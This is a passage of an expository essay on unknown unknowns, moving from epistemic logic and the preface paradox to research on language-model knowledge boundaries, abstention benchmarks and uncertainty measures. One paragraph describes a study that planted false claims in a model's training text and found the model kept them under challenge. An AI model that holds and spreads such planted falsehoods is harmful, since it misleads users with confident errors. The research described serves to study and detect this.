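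Rathke reads $\neg K\Omega$ as the agent's lack of knowledge, and the theorem as showing that an agent can't know that she lacks knowledge. Rathke also concludes that the agent can't tell either way, because $K\neg K\Omega$ is empty whether or not anything is missing. The theorem doesn't support this wider conclusion, because an empty $K\neg K\Omega$ shows only that the agent never knows that something is missing. If nothing is missing, then $K\Omega = \Omega$, so $KK\Omega = K\Omega = \Omega$, which means that in every state the agent knows that nothing is missing.

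The reading of $\neg K\Omega$ is also doubtful. If an agent can't see whether a coin shows heads or tails, there are two states, and she always knows that one of them obtains, so $K\Omega = \Omega$. By Rathke's reading she knows everything, but she doesn't know how the coin landed, and she knows that she doesn't. Every $K(E)$ lies inside $K\Omega$, so in the states in $\neg K\Omega$ the agent knows nothing. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that an agent who knows nothing doesn't know that she knows nothing.

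Rathke's treatment of learning is more useful. An agent who learns something new can then know that she didn't know it before, though she may still wonder whether anything else is missing. In this respect her later self is like the historian in the treaty example.

Other logicians have shown that an agent can suspect, without contradiction, that she is unaware of some things. Dekel and colleagues themselves think it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, as long as he can't say what it is. Schipper reports that Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a logic in which agents can be unsure whether they are aware of everything, which an earlier version of their logic did not allow.

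### Evidence that some unknown unknowns exist

In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has checked and believes every statement in their book, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The author seems entirely reasonable, yet these beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

Suppose the book contains 300 statements, each 99% likely to be true. On average, three will be false. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The author has good reason to believe each statement and equally good reason to expect a few confident errors among them. If all the statements came from one source and were either all true or all false, the average would still be three errors, but the chance of any error would be only 1%. Corrections to the author's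 earlier books would be better evidence of errors in this one than the calculation is.

A less familiar result of Fine's is that, in S4, nobody can know even that a finite list of statements contains a case of their own second-order ignorance. Suppose a person did know this, and the first statement was such a case. Since they don't know that they are ignorant about the first statement, what they know is compatible with a world in which they aren't. By positive introspection, they would still know in that world that the list contained a case, so it would have to be another statement. The same reasoning eliminates that one, and so on until no statement is left.

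This argument depends on positive introspection at every stage. Without it, the author can know that errors remain. Even with it, the author can be 95% confident that errors remain, which is enough for the preface. The argument also works only if the list is finite. If there are infinitely many questions, one can know that some of them are unknown unknowns.

The preface paradox doesn't cover what the book leaves out. The best evidence about such omissions comes from the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. Darwin, for instance, supposed that the parts of the body shed tiny particles that passed to the offspring. In Stanford's account, Darwin never considered the rival idea that parent and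 child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Since scientists today are probably not much better than their predecessors at thinking of alternatives, Stanford concludes that they too are probably missing serious ones.

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach replied that the history is unrepresentative. Scientific output has grown exponentially, so scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, and the leading theories have survived it. Stanford answered that modern funding and peer review may discourage scientists from looking for radically different theories. Fahrbach's point weakens the inference from Darwin's day to ours. But many scientists with the same training may all overlook the same idea, so a theory's survival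 is weaker evidence than it would be if their training varied. Stanford's evidence gives good reason to believe that some fields have unconceived alternatives, but not to estimate how many, because it includes only alternatives that somebody eventually thought of.

Putting a figure on them is hard even in a single case. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot consider two diagnoses, A and B, and give each a probability of 45%. They reserve the remaining 10% for "something we haven't thought of", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. A test then comes back positive. A positive result has a probability of 20% under A and 2% under B. To update their confidence in A they need Bayes' theorem:

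$$P(A \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.20}{0.45 \times 0.20 + 0.45 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times L}$$

Here $L$ is the probability of a positive result if the patient has a disease nobody has thought of. The probability of A is 91% if $L$ is 0 and 45% if $L$ is 1. Nobody can work out how an undescribed disease would affect a test. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the general problem intractable, since solving it would mean predicting the future history of science, and recommended comparing only the hypotheses that people have formulated. That comparison is possible here, because A is ten times as probable as B whatever $L$ is. But a patient deciding whether to accept a risky treatment for A needs to know how probable A is, and the ratio doesn't provide that.

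If one in ten past patients with these symptoms turned out to have a disease on nobody's list, 10% is a reasonable starting point. Past cases are a much poorer guide to $L$, because the diseases doctors overlooked before may have affected the test quite differently from the one they are overlooking now.

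## Why studies of language model knowledge left the category out

Researchers who study what language models know usually ask a model questions that have agreed answers, mark its replies and sort the results. This works well for gaps already identified, but it leaves out most unknown unknowns by design. The clearest example is *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that sorts knowledge into four types and gives a formula for each. It doesn't define unknown unknowns because the topic is "largely underexplored", and it leaves them to future research on both models and humans.

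### Four types of knowledge

A knowledge boundary is the line between what a given model can and cannot answer correctly. The survey starts with $\mathcal{K}$, the set of all knowledge that people have. Each piece of knowledge $k$ comes with a set $Q_k$ of question and answer pairs that express it. For the Treaty of Nanking, one pair would be "In what year did Britain and China sign the treaty?" and "1842", and other pairs would reword the question. Nobody can try every wording, so $\hat{Q}_k$ stands for the pairs that a researcher actually tries. $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The four types are:

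- *Prompt-agnostic known knowledge*: the model gives the right answer under every wording tried. $\{k \in \mathcal{K} : P(a \mid q) > \varepsilon \text{ for all } (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k\}$
- *Prompt-sensitive known knowledge*: some wording gets the right answer, but at least one of those tried does not. $\{k \in \mathcal{K} : P(a \mid q) > \varepsilon \text{ for some } (q,a) \in Q_k, \text{ and } P(a \mid q) < \varepsilon \text{ for some } (q,a) \in \hat{Q}_k\}$
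- *Model-specific unknown knowledge*: people know it, but no wording gets the right answer from this model. $\{k \in \mathcal{K} : P(a \mid q) < \varepsilon \text{ for all } (q,a) \in Q_k\}$
- *Model-agnostic unknown knowledge*: people don't know it either, so there are no pairs. $\{k \in \mathcal{K} : Q_k = \varnothing\}$

The survey also matches these types to the four-way table. It treats prompt-agnostic knowledge as the known knowns, prompt-sensitive knowledge as the unknown knowns, and both kinds of unknown knowledge as known unknowns, which leaves no type for the unknown unknowns.

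### What the formulas leave out

None of the formulas depends on whether the model shows any doubt. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and two models both give "1842" a probability of 0.03 under every wording. One model replies "I don't know" 95% of the time, and the other replies "1843" 95% of the time. Both cases are model-specific unknown knowledge, which the survey matches to known unknowns, even though the second model is making a confident error. The survey discusses assertive wrong answers on unfamiliar topics at some length, but its taxonomy doesn't separate them from gaps that a model admits.

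It would have been easy to add a type for confident errors. A model could be said to make one about $k$ if, under every wording tried, the right answer stays below $\varepsilon$ and the same wrong answer exceeds a second threshold. Xiao and colleagues' "consistent wrong" status works in much the same way. But no such condition can define a missing question, because there is no $q$ to put into the formula. Economists had been defining unawareness formally since the 1990s, but with state spaces instead of question and answer pairs.

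Read strictly, the fourth type is empty, because $\mathcal{K}$ contains only knowledge that people have and the fourth type is the part of $\mathcal{K}$ that people lack. If a piece of knowledge with no pairs were admitted anyway, it would satisfy the first formula, since a condition on every member of an empty set holds automatically. The piece would then, oddly, count as something the model knows under any wording.

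The survey's notation is evidently meant for known unknowns, which are questions that people can ask but can't settle. Such a question has no agreed answer to pair it with, so $Q_k$ is empty. The survey's examples are ambiguous and controversial questions, and the remedies it reviews are for the model to decline to answer or to ask what the user means. But $Q_k$ would also be empty for a question that nobody has ever thought of, so the notation can't distinguish these questions from unsettled ones.

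### Knowledge that neither people nor machines have

In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Yao and colleagues ask whether some knowledge would stay out of reach even if models could train on every kind of data. They call it "dark knowledge" and classify it by whether people, machines or both lack it. People long struggled to work out properties of proteins that neural networks can predict. Machines arguably don't know what hunger and loneliness are like, while people do. The paper gives the origin of the universe and the uncertainty in quantum mechanics as examples of what both lack.

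Those last two examples are known unknowns, since physicists have been arguing about both for generations. The classification sorts questions by who has the knowledge, not by who realises it is missing, so it puts a famous open problem in the same group as a question nobody has conceived. Only a historical example, such as the one about gravity that Amayuelas and colleagues used, could have illustrated the second kind.

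*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) classifies knowledge by how a model could obtain it. A model may be able to answer a query at once or after some reasoning, or it may need documents, a human expert or a new experiment. The paper calls everything else inaccessible. But knowledge can be easy to access and still be an unknown unknown. The drug interaction in the first section may be in every pharmacist's handbook, which would make it documentary knowledge. A search would find it in seconds, but neither the patient nor the chatbot has thought to search.

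### SelfAware and KUQ

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models, have a similar limitation because someone has to write each question and decide which answers are right. They can't include a question nobody has thought of. So researchers who wanted to test whether models recognise their limits collected questions that people already considered unanswerable.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware, one of the first large collections of questions for this purpose. They gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts, working independently with access to search engines, all considered unanswerable. Examples include whether we are alone in the universe and whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the depths of the sea. They added 2,337 similar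 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, then used a program to compare each model's replies with typical expressions of uncertainty.

Yin and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%, also on 100 questions. They present the test as measuring how many of a model's unknowns are known unknowns and how many are unknown unknowns.

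GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the test's answerable questions correctly, and the F1 score for flagging unanswerable questions ignores any confident wrong answers among the rest. The model was right not to flag those questions as unanswerable, so its errors didn't lower its score, but admitting that it didn't know the answers would have. F1 therefore gives a model a higher score for unknown unknowns than for known ones. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 200 answerable questions, and a model flags 80 of the unanswerable ones and doesn't know the answers to 115 of the answerable ones. If it answers all 115 confidently and wrongly, its F1 is 89%. If it admits doubt about all 115, its F1 falls to 54%.

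Amayuelas and colleagues built KUQ, a dataset of known unknowns, by giving each crowd worker a category and asking for a question and an explanation of why nobody can answer it. The six categories are future events, unsolved problems, controversial matters, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguous questions. Three workers then voted on whether the category and explanation were right. The team matched the unanswerable questions with about as many similar ones that have answers.

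GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.76 on KUQ. Training a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters on the dataset raised its score from 0.55 to 0.79 on KUQ and from 0.47 to 0.74 on SelfAware. The training also slightly reduced the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions. The models may mainly have learned what open questions look like. The wording alone of "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" makes it easy to recognise as unanswerable, but a question that a model would confidently get wrong usually looks like any other.

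Questions with false assumptions come closest to testing for unknown unknowns. One example is "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?" Anyone who sincerely asked this would believe that Detroit had won the Games and would not suspect the mistake. A model that corrected the assumption would reveal the error to the user. But the crowd worker who wrote the question knew the assumption was false, so the test covers only false beliefs that somebody has already recognised as false.

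### Where these tests stood in 2026

Researchers were still using both datasets in 2026. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or declines, used KUQ on ten open models. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues built a broader collection, AbstentionBench, from 20 datasets. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists AbstentionBench's reasons for declining to answer: missing context, unclear intent, outdated information, a false premise, an unknown answer or a subjective question.

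AbstentionBench relies on human judgments made in advance. The language model that marks the replies receives reference answers and a label for whether the question calls for declining, according to the instructions reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026). *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark classes questions only as answerable or unanswerable. The benchmark therefore has no class for questions that have an answer which a particular model doesn't know. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole approach because the categories describe the question and are the same for every model, so they can't explain why one model fails where another succeeds.

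Other tests from 2026 do measure what particular models lack. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested was missing between 67% and 93% of a bank of facts, depending on the language. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain, and then removed the correct answers. Abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average. Models that had answered the original questions usually still chose one of the remaining answers, all of which were wrong.

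Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, came closer still to measuring confident errors. They wrote 3,000 questions, split equally among invented people and things, events after a model's training data ended, obscure facts, and values they had blacked out of a document. They tested 14 models in August 2026 and counted wrong answers given without qualification. These made up 11% of the replies from Claude 4.5 Haiku and 65% of those from GPT-4o mini. An overall score that also rewarded calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The models had reasoning turned off and did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems.

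The researchers treated all 3,000 questions as outside the models' knowledge, but on the obscure facts 23.6% of the replies were correct and unqualified. They could be surer that the models lacked the answers to the other questions, because they had often invented the person or blacked out the figure themselves. This makes the errors easy to count, but it also means none of them was unknown to the researchers. The study had no users, so it can't show how many of the errors a reader would have accepted.

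A test of this kind doesn't cover questions that a model can't represent. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a standard form for models to describe gaps in their knowledge, but it still finds little systematic work on such questions.

### Easier meanings of the phrase

Some researchers have applied the phrase "unknown unknown" to something easier to count. In *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA several times and calculated how often it answered correctly. They say that the model knows that it knows if its share of correct answers is above an upper threshold, does not know that it knows if the share is between the upper threshold and a lower one, and does not know that it does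 not know if the share is below the lower threshold.

Of the lower thresholds tested (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), 0.7 gave the best results. A Llama 2 model trained at that setting gave correct answers or appropriate refusals to 78.2% of the quiz questions. But a question that the model answers correctly six times out of ten counts as an unknown unknown at 0.7 and not at 0.5. Getting four answers in ten wrong is also a sign of doubt, which anyone could find by repeating the question.

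The procedure doesn't check whether the model recognises what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues assume that models can't do so before the new training, so they classify no questions as known unknowns at that stage. Their own results contradict this. When they instructed the Llama 2 model, without further training, to say "I don't know" if it couldn't answer, it correctly declined to answer 29.6% of all the TriviaQA questions.

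Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, describe teaching models to acknowledge when they lack knowledge as a way to reduce their unknown unknowns. In their own experiments, a model talks to someone in distress and chooses from a list of 8 or 16 support strategies. They label a conversation "unknown" if none of the model's sampled replies uses the strategy recorded in the dataset, so a model that consistently comforts the person in some other sensible way is counted as lacking knowledge.

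These definitions are useful for choosing training examples, and the training did make models more willing to admit ignorance. But a lower count of unknown unknowns under these definitions means only that a model does better on questions whose answers the researchers already had. It might still make just as many errors that neither its developers nor its users know how to look for.

### False rules that nobody has described

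In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) found the same limitation in research on grammar. Linguists often test models with minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "five terrible weeks" and "a terrible five weeks". These pairs can show whether a model has learned a known construction (a pattern that links a form to a meaning), but they can't reveal that it has learned a false one, because linguists would need to have the false construction in mind to write the pair.

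Suppose an English speaker knows 10,000 constructions, and a model has learned 9,000 of them along with 20,000 that don't exist. Most of the model's grammar is wrong, but it would score 90% on tests based on the real constructions, the same as if it had learned none of the false ones.

To find out whether models learn false constructions, Dunn and Eida collected 100 sentences for each of five basic types, such as the passive. They showed GPT-4 six sentences of the same type and asked it to pick out the three examples of an invented construction, such as the "Reverted Focus construction". GPT-4 grouped the sentences consistently more than 90% of the time, regardless of the invented name or the example sentence. Dunn and Eida looked for a grammatical difference between the groups and found none. With a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, they used a clustering algorithm to look for two groups within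 each type, based on the model's internal activity. They then trained a classifier to predict which group a sentence belonged to. In every case where the algorithm found two groups, the classifier's F1 score was at least 0.93.

These results are weaker evidence of false rules than they seem. The clustering algorithm divides sentences with a flat boundary, and the classifier fits the same kind of boundary, so the classifier is likely to succeed whenever the sentences vary strongly in some respect, grammatical or not. The instructions also stated that a distinction existed, so GPT-4 may have settled on some consistent but irrelevant feature. The experiments still support Dunn and Eida's warning that the usual methods can confirm a construction that isn't there.

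The argument about minimal pairs doesn't depend on the experiments. It concerns a gap in what people know about a model, so the linguist is the one with the unknown unknown. The argument should also hold outside grammar. If a model had picked up a false rule about how two kinds of contract interact, a lawyer who had never imagined such a rule wouldn't write a question to test for it. The rule could go on producing confident errors until one caused enough trouble for somebody to investigate. People can test for a false rule only after somebody discovers it. A linguist who notices a strange grouping, for example, can then describe it and write pairs for it.

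### Older names for the problem

Research in areas such as open-set recognition, distribution shift and error discovery had already largely covered a model's confident errors, so "largely underexplored" was too strong for that half of the category. This research had not covered missing questions or errors that the user shares.

Open-set recognition is the problem of getting a classifier to reject things outside its categories, like the fox in the first section. Researchers usually create the unfamiliar category by withholding one from training, so it is unknown to the network but not to them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Many systems decline to answer when their confidence falls below a single threshold. The paper calls this "an implicitly closed-world rule" because it doesn't separately handle questions that a model shouldn't attempt at all.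 Using SelfAware, the paper shows that one signal separates right answers from wrong ones and a different signal separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. As with the withheld category, the unanswerable questions were known to people, who had written them down and labelled them.

Distribution shift means the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. It helps explain why calibration got worse as images became more corrupted in the experiments Valdenegro-Toro reproduced. It doesn't explain the wrong date for the Treaty of Nanking, because the question is ordinary and a model that learned 1843 from mistaken books is reproducing its training data accurately.

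Research on error discovery comes closest to covering this category. Researchers look for inputs on which a model is confident and wrong, and some called these unknown unknowns long before the 2024 survey. But the search needs a person who can recognise the error. A reviewer who also wrongly remembers 1843 will mark the model's answer as correct, and a reviewer who checks the chatbot's answer to the patient who asks only about a dose will find no error in it.

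## Errors that the model's own uncertainty does not flag

A reviewer who makes the same mistake as a model might still look up the answer if the model showed signs of uncertainty. Researchers have devised dozens of ways to measure this uncertainty. These measures catch many errors on subjects the model has learned little about, but they are much worse at catching falsehoods it learned from its training text. They also miss some errors on questions the model can usually answer.

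### How to measure a model's uncertainty

The measure of uncertainty that takes the least compute is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.45. But a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. "1842" and "They signed it in 1842" give the same date, and the model divides its probability between them. Users can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it whether its answer is true and look at the probability of "yes".

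Semantic entropy gets around the problem of wording by comparing meanings. A program puts the same question $x$ to the model $N$ times and sorts the answers into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$, each with a single meaning. It may count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, or if a numerical measure of their similarity exceeds a threshold. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the standard formula:

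$$SE(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}(C_k) \log_2 \hat{p}(C_k), \qquad \hat{p}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

Here $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in cluster $k$, and logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) has an example from a model with half a billion parameters. Five attempts at a multiple-choice question produced D, A, B, D and C, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.922 bits. The token probabilities for a single answer of "D" had shown no uncertainty at all. (A model that really gave "D" a probability close to 1 would produce it on nearly every attempt, so the two measurements probably used different settings.)

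Probes read the network's internal activity instead, after training on answers that researchers have labelled right or wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, explain why this can reveal uncertainty that other measures miss. The network computes its token probabilities from its internal activity, and the meanings of its answers depend on those probabilities. Each step can lose information but can't add any. In one of their examples, a small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, while its internal activity was close to the pattern associated with uncertainty.

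### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Britain and China signed the Treaty of Nanking, and it answers 1843 every time. There is only one cluster, with a share of 10/10, so

$$SE = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$$

Ten answers of 1842 would also have an entropy of zero, because the formula depends only on how much the answers vary. If seven answers were 1843 and three were 1842, the entropy would be 0.88 bits and the user would have a reason to check.

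An entropy of zero doesn't prove that the model would never give another date. A model that answers 1842 a tenth of the time has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of giving 1843 ten times in a row. Taking more samples would reveal that model's uncertainty, but a model that always answers 1843 would still have an entropy of zero.

Pawar and colleagues found that such agreement on errors is common. They tested four models on seven sets of questions, normally with ten samples per question. Among the questions the models got wrong, the samples formed a single cluster for 39% of ambiguous general-knowledge questions and 99% of summaries of financial texts. The summaries probably made identical errors less often than that, because the program put two summaries in the same cluster if they were similar enough overall, and similar summaries can still contain different figures. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy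 had an AUC of 0.49 on these summaries, no better than guessing. A version that uses degrees of similarity instead of clusters reached 0.75, so the clusters had evidently hidden some real disagreement.

Across the seven sets, the AUC of standard semantic entropy for GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. A score that combined the token probabilities of all the samples did better, at 0.56 to 0.81. When the samples formed one cluster, this score helped less, and 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the set, scored as more certain than the median right answer. A useless score would give 50%. Each set had only 30 to 200 questions, and GPT-5.4 is older than the best models of late 2026.

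### Two worlds with the same training text

Better measures can't solve the whole problem. Imagine two worlds that differ in one fact. Britain and China signed the treaty in 1842 in one and in 1843 in the other. In the 1842 world, an early copying error put 1843 in every book and website, so the training text is the same in both worlds, word for word. A developer in each world trains a model on it, using the same procedure and the same random choices.

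1. Training depends only on the text, the procedure and the random choices, so the two networks are identical.
2. Identical networks have the same internal activity and the same token probabilities when they process the same question. Every uncertainty score is therefore the same too.
3. Any rule that turns scores into warnings must either flag "1843" in both worlds or flag it in neither.
4. "1843" is wrong in one world and right in the other, so the rule makes a mistake in one of them.

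The argument covers every measure described above and any future one, because the two networks are identical. Human ratings don't help if the raters in both worlds learned the date from the same books. A probe needs labels, which could differ between the worlds only if whoever supplied them had evidence that the training text lacked.

The argument only compares one claim across two worlds, not true and false claims within one world, so a score can still be a good guide on average, like a calibrated confidence, without showing which answers are wrong. The argument also assumes that the truth left no trace in the training text. In reality, most texts about the treaty give the date as 1842. If a model trained on them answers 1843, its answer conflicts with much of its training text, and its internal activity may reflect that.

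Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it. A detector has a list of the possible worlds but doesn't know which one is actual. It receives true statements one at a time and must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether a language model produces any false ones. By the theorem, a detector can always do this only if it could also identify the actual world, and that is impossible for most infinite lists of worlds.

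A simple case shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first $n$ are, for some $n$. The language model produces all of them. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. The detector must eventually conclude that the model produces falsehoods, because that is the right verdict if only statement 1 is true. The adversary then shows it statement 2 until it reaches the same verdict, then statement 3, and so on. If this never stops, every statement turns out to be true and the model has produced no falsehoods, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times. (The paper's own example, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, doesn't illustrate the theorem. A detector could identify the right world from the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.)

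Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible for every such list if the detector receives false statements labelled as false. In the case above, learning that statement 5 is false would settle the matter, but someone other than the model would have to know that and label it.

### Planted falsehoods and common misconceptions

Researchers can test part of the two-worlds argument by planting falsehoods in a model's training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The trained models applied the claims in new tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven, and usually kept to them through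 four rounds of argument with another model. Telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles made little difference. In tests with probes, the models' internal activity on the planted claims often resembled their activity on true statements.

The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Models abandoned these claims more readily when challenged, and their internal activity differed between these claims and true statements. This fits the limit of the two-worlds argument, because a world with different gravity would have produced very different physics books.

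Common misconceptions can also leave traces. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.58, but probes trained on labelled answers reached between 0.77 and 0.92. One likely reason is that models learn from books and websites that correct these misconceptions as well as from those that repeat them. The probes may also have learned what the misconceptions in this collection have in common. Either way, people who already knew which beliefs were false supplied the labels, so the probes' success doesn't show that they could find a misconception nobody has corrected.

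### Certain errors on questions that a model can answer

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply when a model has learned the right answer but still gives a wrong one. In that case, a useful signal of the error could exist, and only experiments can show whether the usual uncertainty measures detect it.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly. They asked a model each quiz question six times and kept the questions it always answered correctly. They then repeated these questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a big school project, and collected the new errors. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by a variant of semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose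 the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold.

Simhi and colleagues also tried an introduction about two students preparing for a test, and the same errors tended to recur. This suggests they weren't just the errors that any threshold leaves on the wrong side. Of the high-probability errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on TriviaQA with at least one of the two introductions, 27% occurred with both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

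The introductions were rather strange, and the students' story contained deliberate spelling mistakes. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural introductions, such as a request for a clear and factually accurate answer. The models now got 4% to 11% of the questions wrong, after earlier answering each one correctly six times out of six. They were certain of 9% to 43% of these wrong answers, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Multiplying the extremes gives a rate of about 0.3% to 5% for certain errors on questions that a model could answer. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be accurate.

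To check that the models had the knowledge, the team shifted their internal activity towards the average pattern for right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions they had never answered correctly.

When a model makes an error of this kind with certainty, both the model and a user who asks only once can miss it. The error is easier to expose than a learned falsehood, because a different wording may bring out the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted the errors of two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, this way. They reworded each question and varied the instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. For another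 36%, they never gave a right answer and never expressed doubt.

Adding an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" reduced these persistent confident errors from 36% to 4%. Kim and colleagues removed a question from the count if the model expressed doubt under even one variation, so someone who asks only once would benefit less. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the persistent errors that remained, though results varied widely. The detectors that used the models' internal activity did best on persistent errors.

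### What internal activity reveals

A model's internal activity often shows that it lacks a fact. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty caused by ignorance from uncertainty that arises because a text can continue in many ways. A model that is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" is missing a fact, whereas "Vänern is" has many good continuations. They labelled a small model's uncertainty as ignorance if a much larger model was confident about the next token. Probes of the small model's activity predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also worked on other text, such as code, with an AUC above 0.8.

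These probes detect gaps where the small model is already uncertain about the next token. They aren't designed to find falsehoods it has learned, and Ahdritz and colleagues mention false training text as a separate source of error. If the larger model learned the same falsehood, its confidence is also a poor substitute for the truth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* whether a model's internal activity reflects truth at all, or only whether the model is recalling something. They gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and that city. If it has learned nothing about a person, it may produce a plausible city.

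To tell these errors apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was smaller. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in that model, measured by AUC.

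| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe of activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated when the model had relied on the subject's name as heavily as it does for right answers, so signals that reflect this reliance were bound to detect those errors poorly. But the probe at the last token could have picked up some other sign of falsehood, yet it reached only 0.69. The results are good evidence that these signals mostly track recall.

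Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors, which helps explain why probes look impressive on mixed collections and could do best on the persistent errors in Kim and colleagues' tests. But associated errors were more common on familiar subjects, making up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. People presumably ask about popular subjects more often, so the errors that are hardest to detect may be a larger share of what users see.

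Signals of error are also weak when a model can supply facts separately but combines them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined questions about pairs of scientists for which Llama 3.1 8B could supply each relevant fact separately. Semantic entropy detected the errors with an AUC of 0.52, and the best of three methods based on the model's internal activity reached 0.73.

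Models sometimes give a wrong answer despite having hidden knowledge of the right one, as with the Volvo bus. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that gave wrong answers to factual questions. In a substantial fraction of cases, the researchers could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers even though the model chose another token. Strengthening that token's signal made most of the models choose it in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. This method can't warn users of an error because it requires knowing the right answer first.

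### No measure works for every kind of error

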